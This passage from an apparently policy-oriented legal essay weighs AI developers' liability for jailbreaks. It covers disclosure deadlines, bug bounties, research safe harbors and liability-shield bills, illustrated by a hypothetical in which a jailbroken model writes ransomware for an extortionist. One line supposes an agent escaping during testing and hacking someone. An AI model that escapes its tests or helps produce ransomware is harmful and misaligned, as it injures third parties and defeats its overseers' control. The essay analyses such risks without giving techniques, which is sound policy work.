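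The extra damages would have to be large, because a developer pays them only if it loses. In the table, a developer that does not look has a 20% chance of losing, so testing and repair would be cheaper only if total damages exceeded four and a half times the harm. Ramakrishnan doubts that any change to liability rules can fully offset the incentive not to look, so he also wants the law to require developers to investigate risks.

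Another approach is to keep test results out of court, as American law already does with some safety analyses in other fields. Plaintiffs cannot use the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports as evidence in damages suits, although they can use the facts its investigators gather. Under a 2005 statute, hospitals can send analyses of their mistakes to patient safety organizations without having to give them to plaintiffs, but plaintiffs can still obtain the patient's ordinary medical records.

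Uncertain legal protection can be worse than none. Companies that suffer a hack often have lawyers direct the investigation to try to keep the findings confidential. Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods reported in 2023 that lawyers often discouraged investigators from writing their findings down, in case a court ordered the company to hand them over. As a result, companies learned less from the attacks.

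Full protection would badly weaken the patient's case in variant A, because she could no longer prove that the developer had known for six weeks. A narrower rule could protect a test result only while the developer was repairing the problem at a reasonable pace. This would give the developer a reason to test its model and fix what it found, though judges would still have to decide what pace was reasonable.

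### How coordinated disclosure works in software

Software companies once had similar reasons to avoid hearing about flaws, and many treated the people who reported them as a nuisance or a threat. Most large vendors now accept coordinated disclosure, which usually works as follows:

1. A researcher finds a vulnerability and reports it privately to the vendor, or to a coordinator if the vendor is hard to reach or several vendors are affected.
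2. The vendor confirms the flaw and starts work on a patch, while the researcher keeps quiet until a deadline.
3. The vendor releases the patch.
4. The researcher or the coordinator publishes a description, so that customers know to install it.

If the vendor misses the deadline, the researcher may publish anyway.

The best-known coordinator is the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which began in 1988. In its early years it generally waited for vendors before publishing, and some took very long. Frustrated researchers began posting full details on public mailing lists such as Bugtraq, founded in 1993, which embarrassed vendors into acting but also helped attackers. As a compromise, the center adopted a fixed 45-day deadline in 2000, and Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in Google's and other companies' software, chose 90 days in 2014. Project Zero allows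 only seven days if attackers are already using the flaw.

There is evidence that the threat of publication prompts vendors to fix flaws. Ashish Arora and colleagues found in 2010 that disclosing a flaw made the vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) note in *FLARE-AI* that US civilian agencies must now have disclosure policies and that the Food and Drug Administration includes coordinated disclosure in its guidance on medical devices.

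### Why jailbreaks fit this process badly

A jailbreak found on one company's model may also work on its competitors' models, and the only way to find out is to test each one. A software flaw, by contrast, usually affects one product or a component that vendors can identify. A researcher who reports a jailbreak to only one developer leaves the other affected developers exposed. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share such reports with competitors.

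A repair may also be partial. Because a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, a jailbreak that worked nine times in ten might still work once in fifty after the repair. Old jailbreaks can also work on new models. *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) reports on tests by 0DIN, which pays researchers for jailbreaks and sells a tool for detecting them. Of the jailbreaks in its catalog, 130 worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and at least 11 on Fable 5, where the government's order cut testing short. The trend is encouraging, but a developer that released a model without trying published jailbreaks on it would have little excuse if one of them worked.

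A software advisory prompts customers to install a patch, but users of a closed model have nothing to install when a jailbreak is published. Anyone who reads the details can use the jailbreak at once on any model still vulnerable to it. This risk weighs against publishing the technique even after one developer has repaired its model. It doesn't justify hiding the jailbreak's existence, its severity or how long the repair took, because disclosing those facts would put pressure on slow developers without helping criminals.

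Many companies also give researchers nowhere to report flaws. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) examined 264 AI vendors and found that 64% had some channel for reporting flaws, while 18% explicitly recognized flaws specific to AI. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, write that Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programs. Google has said that such problems need long-term work, and it relies on feedback buttons in its products. Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI in October 2025 about a universal jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. He and Gleave suspect that fear of liability may be one reason for the silence, though a disorganized or understaffed team would also explain it.

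### Proposals for shared reporting

Longpre and colleagues compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws. Three let people report anonymously, and eight shared or coordinated reports with other organizations. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields, so reporting one jailbreak to several companies could mean entering much the same information each time.

Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) consulted 49 experts and built a free tool that prepares one report of an AI flaw for many recipients. The report has six required fields and up to 30 in total. The person reporting chooses who receives it, and the tool keeps no central copy because a store of unfixed jailbreaks would attract criminals. When the researchers released the tool in July 2026, they described it in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* as a demonstration that could deliver reports to only a few organizations.

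*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) recommends disclosure centers that send each report to the organizations subscribed to its subject. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would go further and create an independent clearinghouse to grade each jailbreak, notify all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time, and give the developers a limited time to fix it. The clearinghouse would also publish statistics on how long each company took.

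A clearinghouse would make cases like variant A easier to decide, because it would have a dated record of when each developer learned of the jailbreak and an outsider's rating of how serious it was. For the same reason, a developer worried about lawsuits might decline to join. Membership would probably have to be compulsory, or a condition of a benefit such as a liability shield.

### What companies pay for jailbreaks

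A bug bounty pays outsiders who find flaws. In February 2025, Anthropic ran a public contest in which participants tried to get past its filters and obtain answers to eight levels of questions about weapons. According to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, 339 people took part and held more than 300,000 chats. Four teams shared $55,000, and one of them passed every level with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic's next program opened that May and offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Bug Bounties for Model Vulnerabilities* (2025).

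In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) doubled its reward for a universal jailbreak in biology to $50,000. Participants must apply and sign a confidentiality agreement. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that OpenAI's agreement covers all prompts, answers and findings, and that Anthropic's program for weapons jailbreaks bars participants from disclosing even repaired jailbreaks without Anthropic's consent. It is unclear whether a participant may warn another developer whose model has the same weakness. A researcher who refuses to sign has no safe way to report a weapons jailbreak directly to either company.

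Some secrecy is necessary, since a published jailbreak for biological weapons could do enormous harm. A permanent ban on discussing jailbreaks the developer has fixed is harder to justify. Such a ban can also hinder lawsuits, because although a judge can order a developer to hand over confidential reports, a victim who has never heard of a jailbreak may not know to ask for them.

Anthropic's program for reporting Fable 5 jailbreaks that enable hacking is more open than the weapons program. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without a confidentiality agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish after coordinating the timing with Anthropic. The program pays nothing. Anthropic started it after the government's order in June, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave think outside pressure explains its openness. But the order could also have given developers another reason not to invite reports. It followed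 a report by researchers who had found a jailbreak, which suggests that a single report can take a product off the market. Anthropic warned in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would essentially halt new releases across the industry.

### Research safe harbors

Testing a model for jailbreaks usually means asking it for things the developer's terms forbid. The developer could then close the researcher's account, sue for breach of contract or accuse the researcher of hacking. A research safe harbor is a promise or law that protects people who test in good faith from these consequences. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre argue in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (2024) that the implied threat of a ban discourages independent safety work.

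The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American hacking law, makes it a crime to access a computer without authorization and lets victims sue. In May 2022 the Department of Justice told its prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research, defined as testing, investigating or correcting a security flaw. The policy requires researchers to try to avoid harming anyone. It does not bind state prosecutors and, according to Mondaq, has no effect on civil suits.

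It is unclear whether jailbreaking breaks this law. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people who are allowed to use a computer system do not break the law merely because they have an improper purpose for using information available to them. A researcher with an ordinary account could rely on that ruling, but a developer might answer that a filter is a technical barrier and that the researcher broke through it. It is also unclear whether the 2022 policy covers jailbreaking, because a model that gives a dangerous answer may not have a "security flaw" in the usual sense.

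*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) proposed that AI companies voluntarily promise not to take legal action against good-faith researchers who follow established disclosure practices, and not to close their accounts. Its most important condition is that a company must not be the only judge of good faith, because it could then withdraw protection from anyone whose findings embarrassed it. Meta and Anthropic were each the only judge under their terms at the time.

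In January 2026 the bounty platform HackerOne (2026) published standard safe harbor terms for AI testing that companies can adopt. According to CyberScoop, the platform meant to build on the 2022 policy by extending similar protection to research on unintended model behavior. HackerOne's general safe harbor excludes research done for extortion and uses common practice among security researchers as the standard for resolving disagreements about good faith. This is more neutral than relying on the company's own opinion, but the safe harbor does not name anyone to apply the standard.

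Companies worry that criminals will claim to be researchers. The extortionist in the hospital case could not plausibly do so, because he used the ransomware. If the developer caught someone after the model had written the ransomware but before any attack, that person's claim would be harder to judge. The developer could ask whether he had reported the jailbreak promptly and whether he had obtained more dangerous material than he needed to prove that the jailbreak worked. A safe harbor need not stop a developer from acting on an alert, because the developer can suspend the account while it checks.

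A safe harbor binds only the company or government that grants it. It would not stop a patient from suing a researcher if an extortionist had used the researcher's jailbreak against the patient.

### How long a developer can wait

No statute or court decision gives developers a fixed number of days to repair a jailbreak. In variant A, the developer would probably point out that its six weeks, or 42 days, fell within the CERT Coordination Center's 45-day deadline. But that deadline sets how long researchers stay silent, and it assumes that few other people know about the flaw. The jailbreak in the hospital case was public, so Project Zero's seven-day deadline for flaws already under attack is the closer comparison. The patient would still have to show that criminals were likely to use the jailbreak that quickly.

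Under the earlier invented figures for safeguards, a public jailbreak adds about $480,000 in harm each week. Repairing it two weeks sooner would prevent about $960,000 in harm, so a careful company would pay for extra staff to do that if they cost less than this amount.

A developer's own promises also matter. Anthropic has said it will start deploying preliminary measures as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe kind, and that a team will monitor its main reporting channels around the clock. Its draft severity scale allows a higher rating when no fix will be available soon, so a developer that had adopted the scale would find it hard to argue that a jailbreak was less urgent because it was difficult to fix.

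A jury could reasonably expect a developer to confirm a report of a public ransomware jailbreak within a day or two and add some temporary protection within about a week, though a precise fix could take longer. On that view, six weeks without any protection was careless. If the developer had tightened its filters in the first week and the extortionist had still got through, the patient would have a much weaker case.

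The date of the attack also matters for causation. If a careful developer would have needed ten days to repair the flaw and the extortionist had attacked on day five, the delay would have made no difference. In variant A he attacked after six weeks, so the patient only has to show that a reasonable repair would have been ready by then and would have stopped him.

A developer that had not read the researcher's report would have a poor defense if the report had gone to the company's own address for such reports, and a better one if the researcher had only mentioned the jailbreak in a reply on social media. The patient should ask for records quickly, because companies may delete them soon. Anthropic, for instance, keeps customer data from Fable 5 for 30 days to study jailbreaks. A company that deleted its logs after 30 days might have lost the earliest evidence by the sixth week.

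### Whether the person who published the jailbreak should pay

The patient could also bring a negligence claim against the expert who posted the jailbreak, arguing that it was foreseeable that a criminal would copy it. The expert would reply that the First Amendment protects publishing information, and American courts have usually been reluctant to hold authors liable for what readers do. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became severely ill after relying on a mushroom guide, and a federal appeals court held that the publisher had no duty to check the book's accuracy.

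Intent can affect whether someone who shares a jailbreak is liable. In *Rice v. Paladin* (1997), a murderer had followed a manual for contract killers, and its publisher conceded for the purposes of its motion that it had meant to help criminals. An appeals court held that the First Amendment did not bar the victims' families from suing the publisher for aiding and abetting. An expert who sold a jailbreak to an extortion gang would be in a similar position. An expert who posted it to warn the public or to show off would not be, unless other evidence showed a wish to help criminals.

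Negligence liability for people who publish jailbreaks would encourage them to report privately first. But it would fall on individuals who could rarely afford to pay the patient, and it would discourage the publication that makes slow companies act. It could also reduce what the patient recovers. Suppose the jury moved half of the developer's 20% share of the fault to the expert. In a state where each defendant pays only its own share, the developer would owe $300,000 of her $3 million losses instead of $600,000, and she would have to try to collect the other $300,000 from the expert.

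A fair rule would depend on what the publisher did before posting. Someone who posts a ready-to-use jailbreak for ransomware without telling the developer creates a danger with very little public benefit, and a court could reasonably call that careless if the First Amendment allowed it. But someone who reports the jailbreak, waits 45 days without an answer and then publishes only its existence and severity is behaving much as software researchers are expected to. If a criminal later worked out the technique, the developer that ignored the report would have little basis for blaming the person who sent it.

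## Liability shields in exchange for safety standards

With a liability shield, someone decides before an attack whether the developer's safeguards are good enough, instead of leaving the question to a jury afterward. Proposals differ in how much protection they offer and how much they require in return.

### Four strengths of shield

Suppose the developer in the hospital case held a valid safety certificate when the extortionist attacked. Suppose also that, without a shield, a jury would find the developer careless and order it to pay $3 million to the patient and $20 million to the hospital. The certificate could affect those awards in four ways.

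| Shield | Patient receives | Hospital receives |
|---|---|---|
| Full immunity | Nothing | Nothing |
| Damages capped at $10 million per attack | $1.3 million | $8.7 million |
| Rebuttable presumption of care | $3 million if she overcomes the presumption | $20 million if it overcomes the presumption |
| Certificate counts only as evidence | $3 million unless the certificate changes the jury's mind | $20 million unless the certificate changes the jury's mind |

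Full immunity defeats both claims even in variant A, in which the developer had known of the jailbreak for six weeks. The cap hurts victims most when there are many of them. If one attack closed a hundred such hospitals and the victims shared the $10 million in proportion to their losses, the patient would get about $13,000.

Under a rebuttable presumption, the court assumes the developer took reasonable care until the plaintiff proves otherwise. A negligence plaintiff already has to prove carelessness, so this changes little unless the statute demands unusually strong proof. The presumption also does not defeat a strict product liability claim, which does not depend on how careful the seller was. If the statute instead treats the certificate as evidence, courts would handle it much as they now handle proof that a company followed safety regulations.

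### Shields in other industries

Jim Dempsey, who teaches cybersecurity law at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed a liability shield for software vendors in his 2024 paper *Standards for Software Liability*. Products would have to meet a minimum standard, and a vendor would be liable for well-known and easily avoidable flaws, such as a default password shared by every copy, even if it had followed good development practices. Those practices would give the vendor a safe harbor only for flaws that are harder to find.

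Ohio's 2018 data security law bases its liability shield only on a company's security program. A business sued in tort over poor security after hackers steal personal data has a defense if it wrote and followed a program that reasonably conforms to a recognized framework. What the program must include depends partly on the size of the business and the sensitivity of its data. When the publisher of a framework revises it, the business has a year to update its program.

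The SAFETY Act of 2002 protects companies that sell anti-terrorism technology. The Department of Homeland Security reviews each product, and its basic approval caps the seller's liability at the amount of insurance the department requires. A higher approval gives the seller a presumption of immunity, which a plaintiff can overcome by proving that the seller got the approval through fraud or willful misconduct. The cap at least guarantees victims some money, but it would be harder to copy for AI while insurers are excluding AI losses. The department can approve a scanner once, but it would have to keep re-examining an AI model as the developer changes it.

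Congress gave gun makers much broader protection without requiring them to meet new safety standards in return. The Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act of 2005 bars most suits against manufacturers and sellers over crimes that other people commit with their guns. Victims can still sue for negligent entrustment or for knowing violations of laws on selling or marketing guns. Families of people killed at Sandy Hook Elementary School relied on the exception for marketing laws to sue Remington, whose insurers agreed in 2022 to pay $73 million. In 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously rejected Mexico's suit against Smith & Wesson and other companies because Mexico had not plausibly alleged that they had aided illegal gun sales.

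The gun statute also allows some claims over defective designs. But if someone fired the gun while deliberately committing a crime, the statute treats that crime as the sole proximate cause of the injury. A similar rule for AI would defeat the patient's best argument on causation, that the developer's safeguards existed to stop criminals. She would probably have to prove negligent entrustment, for example by showing that the developer kept serving the extortionist after he repeatedly asked for ransomware.

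### Ball's proposal for private certifiers

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes full immunity for developers that volunteer for private oversight. The system would work as follows:

1. A legislature creates a commission that licenses private certifiers. They must have technical and legal expertise and be independent of the AI industry.
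2. A developer that wants to join chooses a certifier, which publishes safety standards and audits the developer every year.
3. A certified developer is immune from tort claims over harm that users do with its models.
4. The developer loses this immunity if it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The certifier can also withdraw it if the developer stops meeting the standards.
5. The commission audits the certifiers and can revoke the license of any that behaves negligently, for instance by ignoring a developer's violations.

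Ball expects competition among certifiers to keep costs down and produce better ways of testing models. Competition could also lead developers to choose the most lenient certifier. His main safeguard against this is that revoking a certifier's license would end the immunity of every developer it had certified, so a careful developer would have a reason to avoid a certifier with careless clients. He also suggests requiring certifiers' employees to sell their shares in AI companies and limiting how many employees come from the industry.

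The threat of revocation would be hard to carry out. Only a handful of companies build the most capable models, and if most of them used one certifier, the commission would have to expose most of the industry to lawsuits to punish that certifier. Revocation would also not help the patient unless it applied to injuries that had already happened.

In variant A, the patient would have to show that six weeks of inaction was grossly negligent or reckless. In variant B, where an expert needed forty hours to find a new jailbreak, she would almost certainly lose. Ball's immunity does not cover harm from a developer's own use of its models, so a company whose agent escaped during testing and hacked someone could still be liable.

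Ball defends immunity by comparing AI to telephones and electricity. A fraudster's victims cannot sue the phone company, and he argues that intelligence has so many uses that almost any misuse is foreseeable. But a phone company doesn't write the fraudster's script, whereas in the hospital case the model wrote the ransomware, and the developer could screen each request and close the account. Ball also notes that many industries with this protection are among the most heavily regulated in America, but a developer could decline to join his system.

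He also suggests weaker versions. Immunity could apply only to incidents below a threshold, such as $500 million in property damage. Above it, developers would get either a presumption of care or no protection. Or certification could create only a presumption of care in every case, though he expects some developers would then not bother to join.

### California's SB 813

California considered a similar plan in 2025. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's staff analysis, *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), private organizations chosen by the attorney general would certify models and applications. Certification would be a complete defense to claims for personal injury or property damage caused by a certified model, except in cases of intentional misconduct. The bill's sponsor, the organization Fathom, hoped to become a certifier, and Ball was a fellow there when he published his proposal.

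The defense also covered companies that used certified models. The committee's staff gave the example of a company that notices serious problems with certified self-driving software but puts its cars on the road anyway. If one of the cars killed a pedestrian, the family could not recover damages from the company or the developer. The staff also warned that companies using a certified model would have a reason not to examine its dangers, because nobody could then accuse them of causing harm intentionally.

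No AI developer appeared on the committee's list of supporters. Consumer groups and plaintiffs' lawyers opposed the immunity, while technology trade groups objected to vague terms such as "heightened care" and to the industry's exclusion from the certifying organizations. In April 2025 the bill's author, state senator Jerry McNerney, agreed to replace the defense with a rebuttable presumption that only developers could use. A plaintiff could rebut the presumption with any admissible evidence that the court found contrary to it.

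Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on September 9, 2026, without even that presumption. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives nobody immunity. It requires a state agency to set criteria for independent auditors by 2028, but does not require developers to hire one. In a lawsuit, an audit done to a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the claim. In the hospital case, the developer could show jurors a favorable audit, and the patient could reply that the audit took place before anyone reported the jailbreak.

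### Senator Lummis's RISE Act

Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the RISE Act in June 2025. It would protect developers from civil suits over errors their models make when doctors, lawyers and other licensed professionals use them to serve clients. In return, developers would have to publish documents describing each model's abilities, limits and intended behavior, and update them within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering an important new kind of failure. Developers would lose the protection if they engaged in reckless or intentional misconduct.

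The bill would not affect the patient's claim, because the extortionist was not a professional serving a client. Its reasoning also fits jailbreaks poorly, because publishing a model's limits lets a doctor check its advice but would not have made the extortionist more careful. The bill has not become law, and Lummis did not run for re-election in 2026.

### Illinois's SB 3444

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), introduced as SB 3444, would have protected developers from liability for "critical harms" if they had published a safety protocol and a report on the model, and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. The bill defines critical harms as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm would also have to involve a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model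 that did something criminal without meaningful human intervention.

The hospital case falls outside the bill because it involves too little harm and a person directed the attack. But the bill would have covered a jailbreak that helped terrorists make a chemical weapon. Victims' families could sue the developer for negligence if the weapon killed 99 people and did little other damage, but they would have to prove recklessness or intent if it killed 100. Ball's version with a threshold instead gives developers less protection as the harm grows.

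The bill required little of developers in return. The protocol had to describe the developer's safeguards and how the developer judged their effectiveness, but the bill set no minimum level of robustness. The developer had to follow its protocol only "prior to the release" of the model. People discover many jailbreaks after release, so a developer that ignored its promises to fix them could have kept the protection unless it was reckless.

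OpenAI backed the bill in April 2026, while Anthropic opposed it as a "get-out-of-jail-free card", according to *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026). Weil called the bill's approach "pretty indefensible". In May an OpenAI representative told the Illinois Senate that "we do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444" (Miller, 2026, *It's just a bill*). She said OpenAI had supported the bill as a step toward consistent safety rules, and that some people had taken its silence on the safe harbor as an endorsement.

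The bill never got out of committee, according to the Illinois General Assembly's online record, *SB3444* (2026). Illinois instead enacted SB 315, which both companies had endorsed. That law also has a "safe harbor", but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as a way to comply by meeting an equivalent set of rules, which is not immunity from victims' lawsuits.

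### The case for a shield

A developer that knows the standard in advance can decide how much to spend on safeguards without guessing what a jury will think years later. A careful developer with a reliable certificate of compliance would also have no reason to make its model refuse more requests just to protect itself against a mistaken verdict.

A shield can also reward robustness sooner than negligence law, under which strong safeguards benefit a developer mainly if somebody is hurt and sues. A developer that had to pass a demanding test to get a shield would benefit as soon as it passed. The Reason Foundation's *California’s Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* similarly argues that the original California bill would reward early action and make the law more predictable.

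Lawsuits are also an expensive way to pay victims. Ball cites estimates that only about half of the money paid in tort litigation reaches them, compared with about 85% under the federal vaccine compensation program. But unlike that program, his proposal includes no fund for people who are injured, so the patient would get nothing.

### The case against a shield

A standard for jailbreaks can be out of date within months. Suppose a shield requires the better level of safeguards, which costs the developer $10 million a year. Two years later, more capable models can do three times as much harm, and improved filters have cut users' losses at the strongest level from $18 million to $4 million. Moving to the strongest level would now cost the developer and its users a combined $6 million and prevent $21 million of harm. If nobody had updated the standard, a developer with full immunity would stay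 at the better level to save $2 million. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that conditional shields could freeze the industry's safety practices in this way.

Certifiers that compete for clients have a reason to be lenient, and experimental evidence suggests that payment arrangements matter. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors often reported illegal levels as legal. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) tested a system that assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings. Auditors under this system were about 80% less likely to report an illegal reading as legal, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution.

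California's new law addresses only part of this problem. It lets auditors accept payment from the companies they assess as long as the payment does not depend on the result, so an auditor that hopes to be rehired may still hesitate to fail a client. Assigning auditors at random would help more, but it would end the competition that Ball wants.

The most basic objection is that somebody still has to bear the loss when the developer is shielded. In an earlier essay in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, Ball suggested that developers and their customers could divide many risks by contract. A reader replied that an injured bystander has no contract with the developer, and that making her bear the loss from the developer's carelessness is also a policy choice. She is also less able than the developer to prevent the harm. A legislature could meet this objection by making shielded developers pay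 into a compensation fund, with larger contributions from those whose models are easier to jailbreak.

### A standard for jailbreaks

Dempsey's combination of a minimum standard for the product and a safe harbor for good process would suit jailbreaks better than the conditions in SB 3444. The minimum standard could require that independent experts using automated tools need at least a set amount of time or money to find a universal jailbreak, with separate tests for subjects such as ransomware and biological weapons. It could also require the model to resist, at least with temporary protection, jailbreaks that have been public for more than a week.

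The process standard could require the developer to confirm serious reports within two days, keep logs and act on alerts about suspicious accounts. A developer that met both standards would be protected if someone then got past its safeguards with a new jailbreak.

Under these rules, the developer in variant A would lose its protection because it left a public jailbreak working for six weeks. The developer in variant B would probably keep its protection if the extortionist attacked soon after the expert posted the jailbreak. An open-weight model could rarely meet the product standard, since users can remove its safeguards. Ball would allow separate standards for open-weight models, which might cover what the developer removed from the training data and how it tested altered copies. Otherwise, ordinary negligence law would still apply to their developers.

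Someone would have to keep the required figures up to date. Ohio's one-year grace period is too long for jailbreaks, since safeguards can improve greatly within six months, as they did in the British tests. A June 2026 version of SB 813 would have had a state commission set standards for robustness and foreseeable misuse and review them at least once a year, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). The signed law only requires the agency to review its criteria "regularly".

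A legislature could write the testing method into the statute and let a public testing body change the passing score every three months. Developers should be able to comment on the score, because they know the most about their safeguards, but not vote on it, because a low score would save them all money. The body could also tie the score to what the best comparable models had achieved nine months earlier. The score would rise as safeguards improved, though developers could keep it down by all improving slowly.

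The less confident a legislature is in its safety standard, the weaker the liability shield should be. Full immunity leaves victims without compensation from the developer when the standard's test is wrong. The law could instead presume that the developer took reasonable care and let a victim overcome that presumption with strong evidence. This would give a careful developer some certainty, while still letting the victim show that the test missed an obvious weakness.
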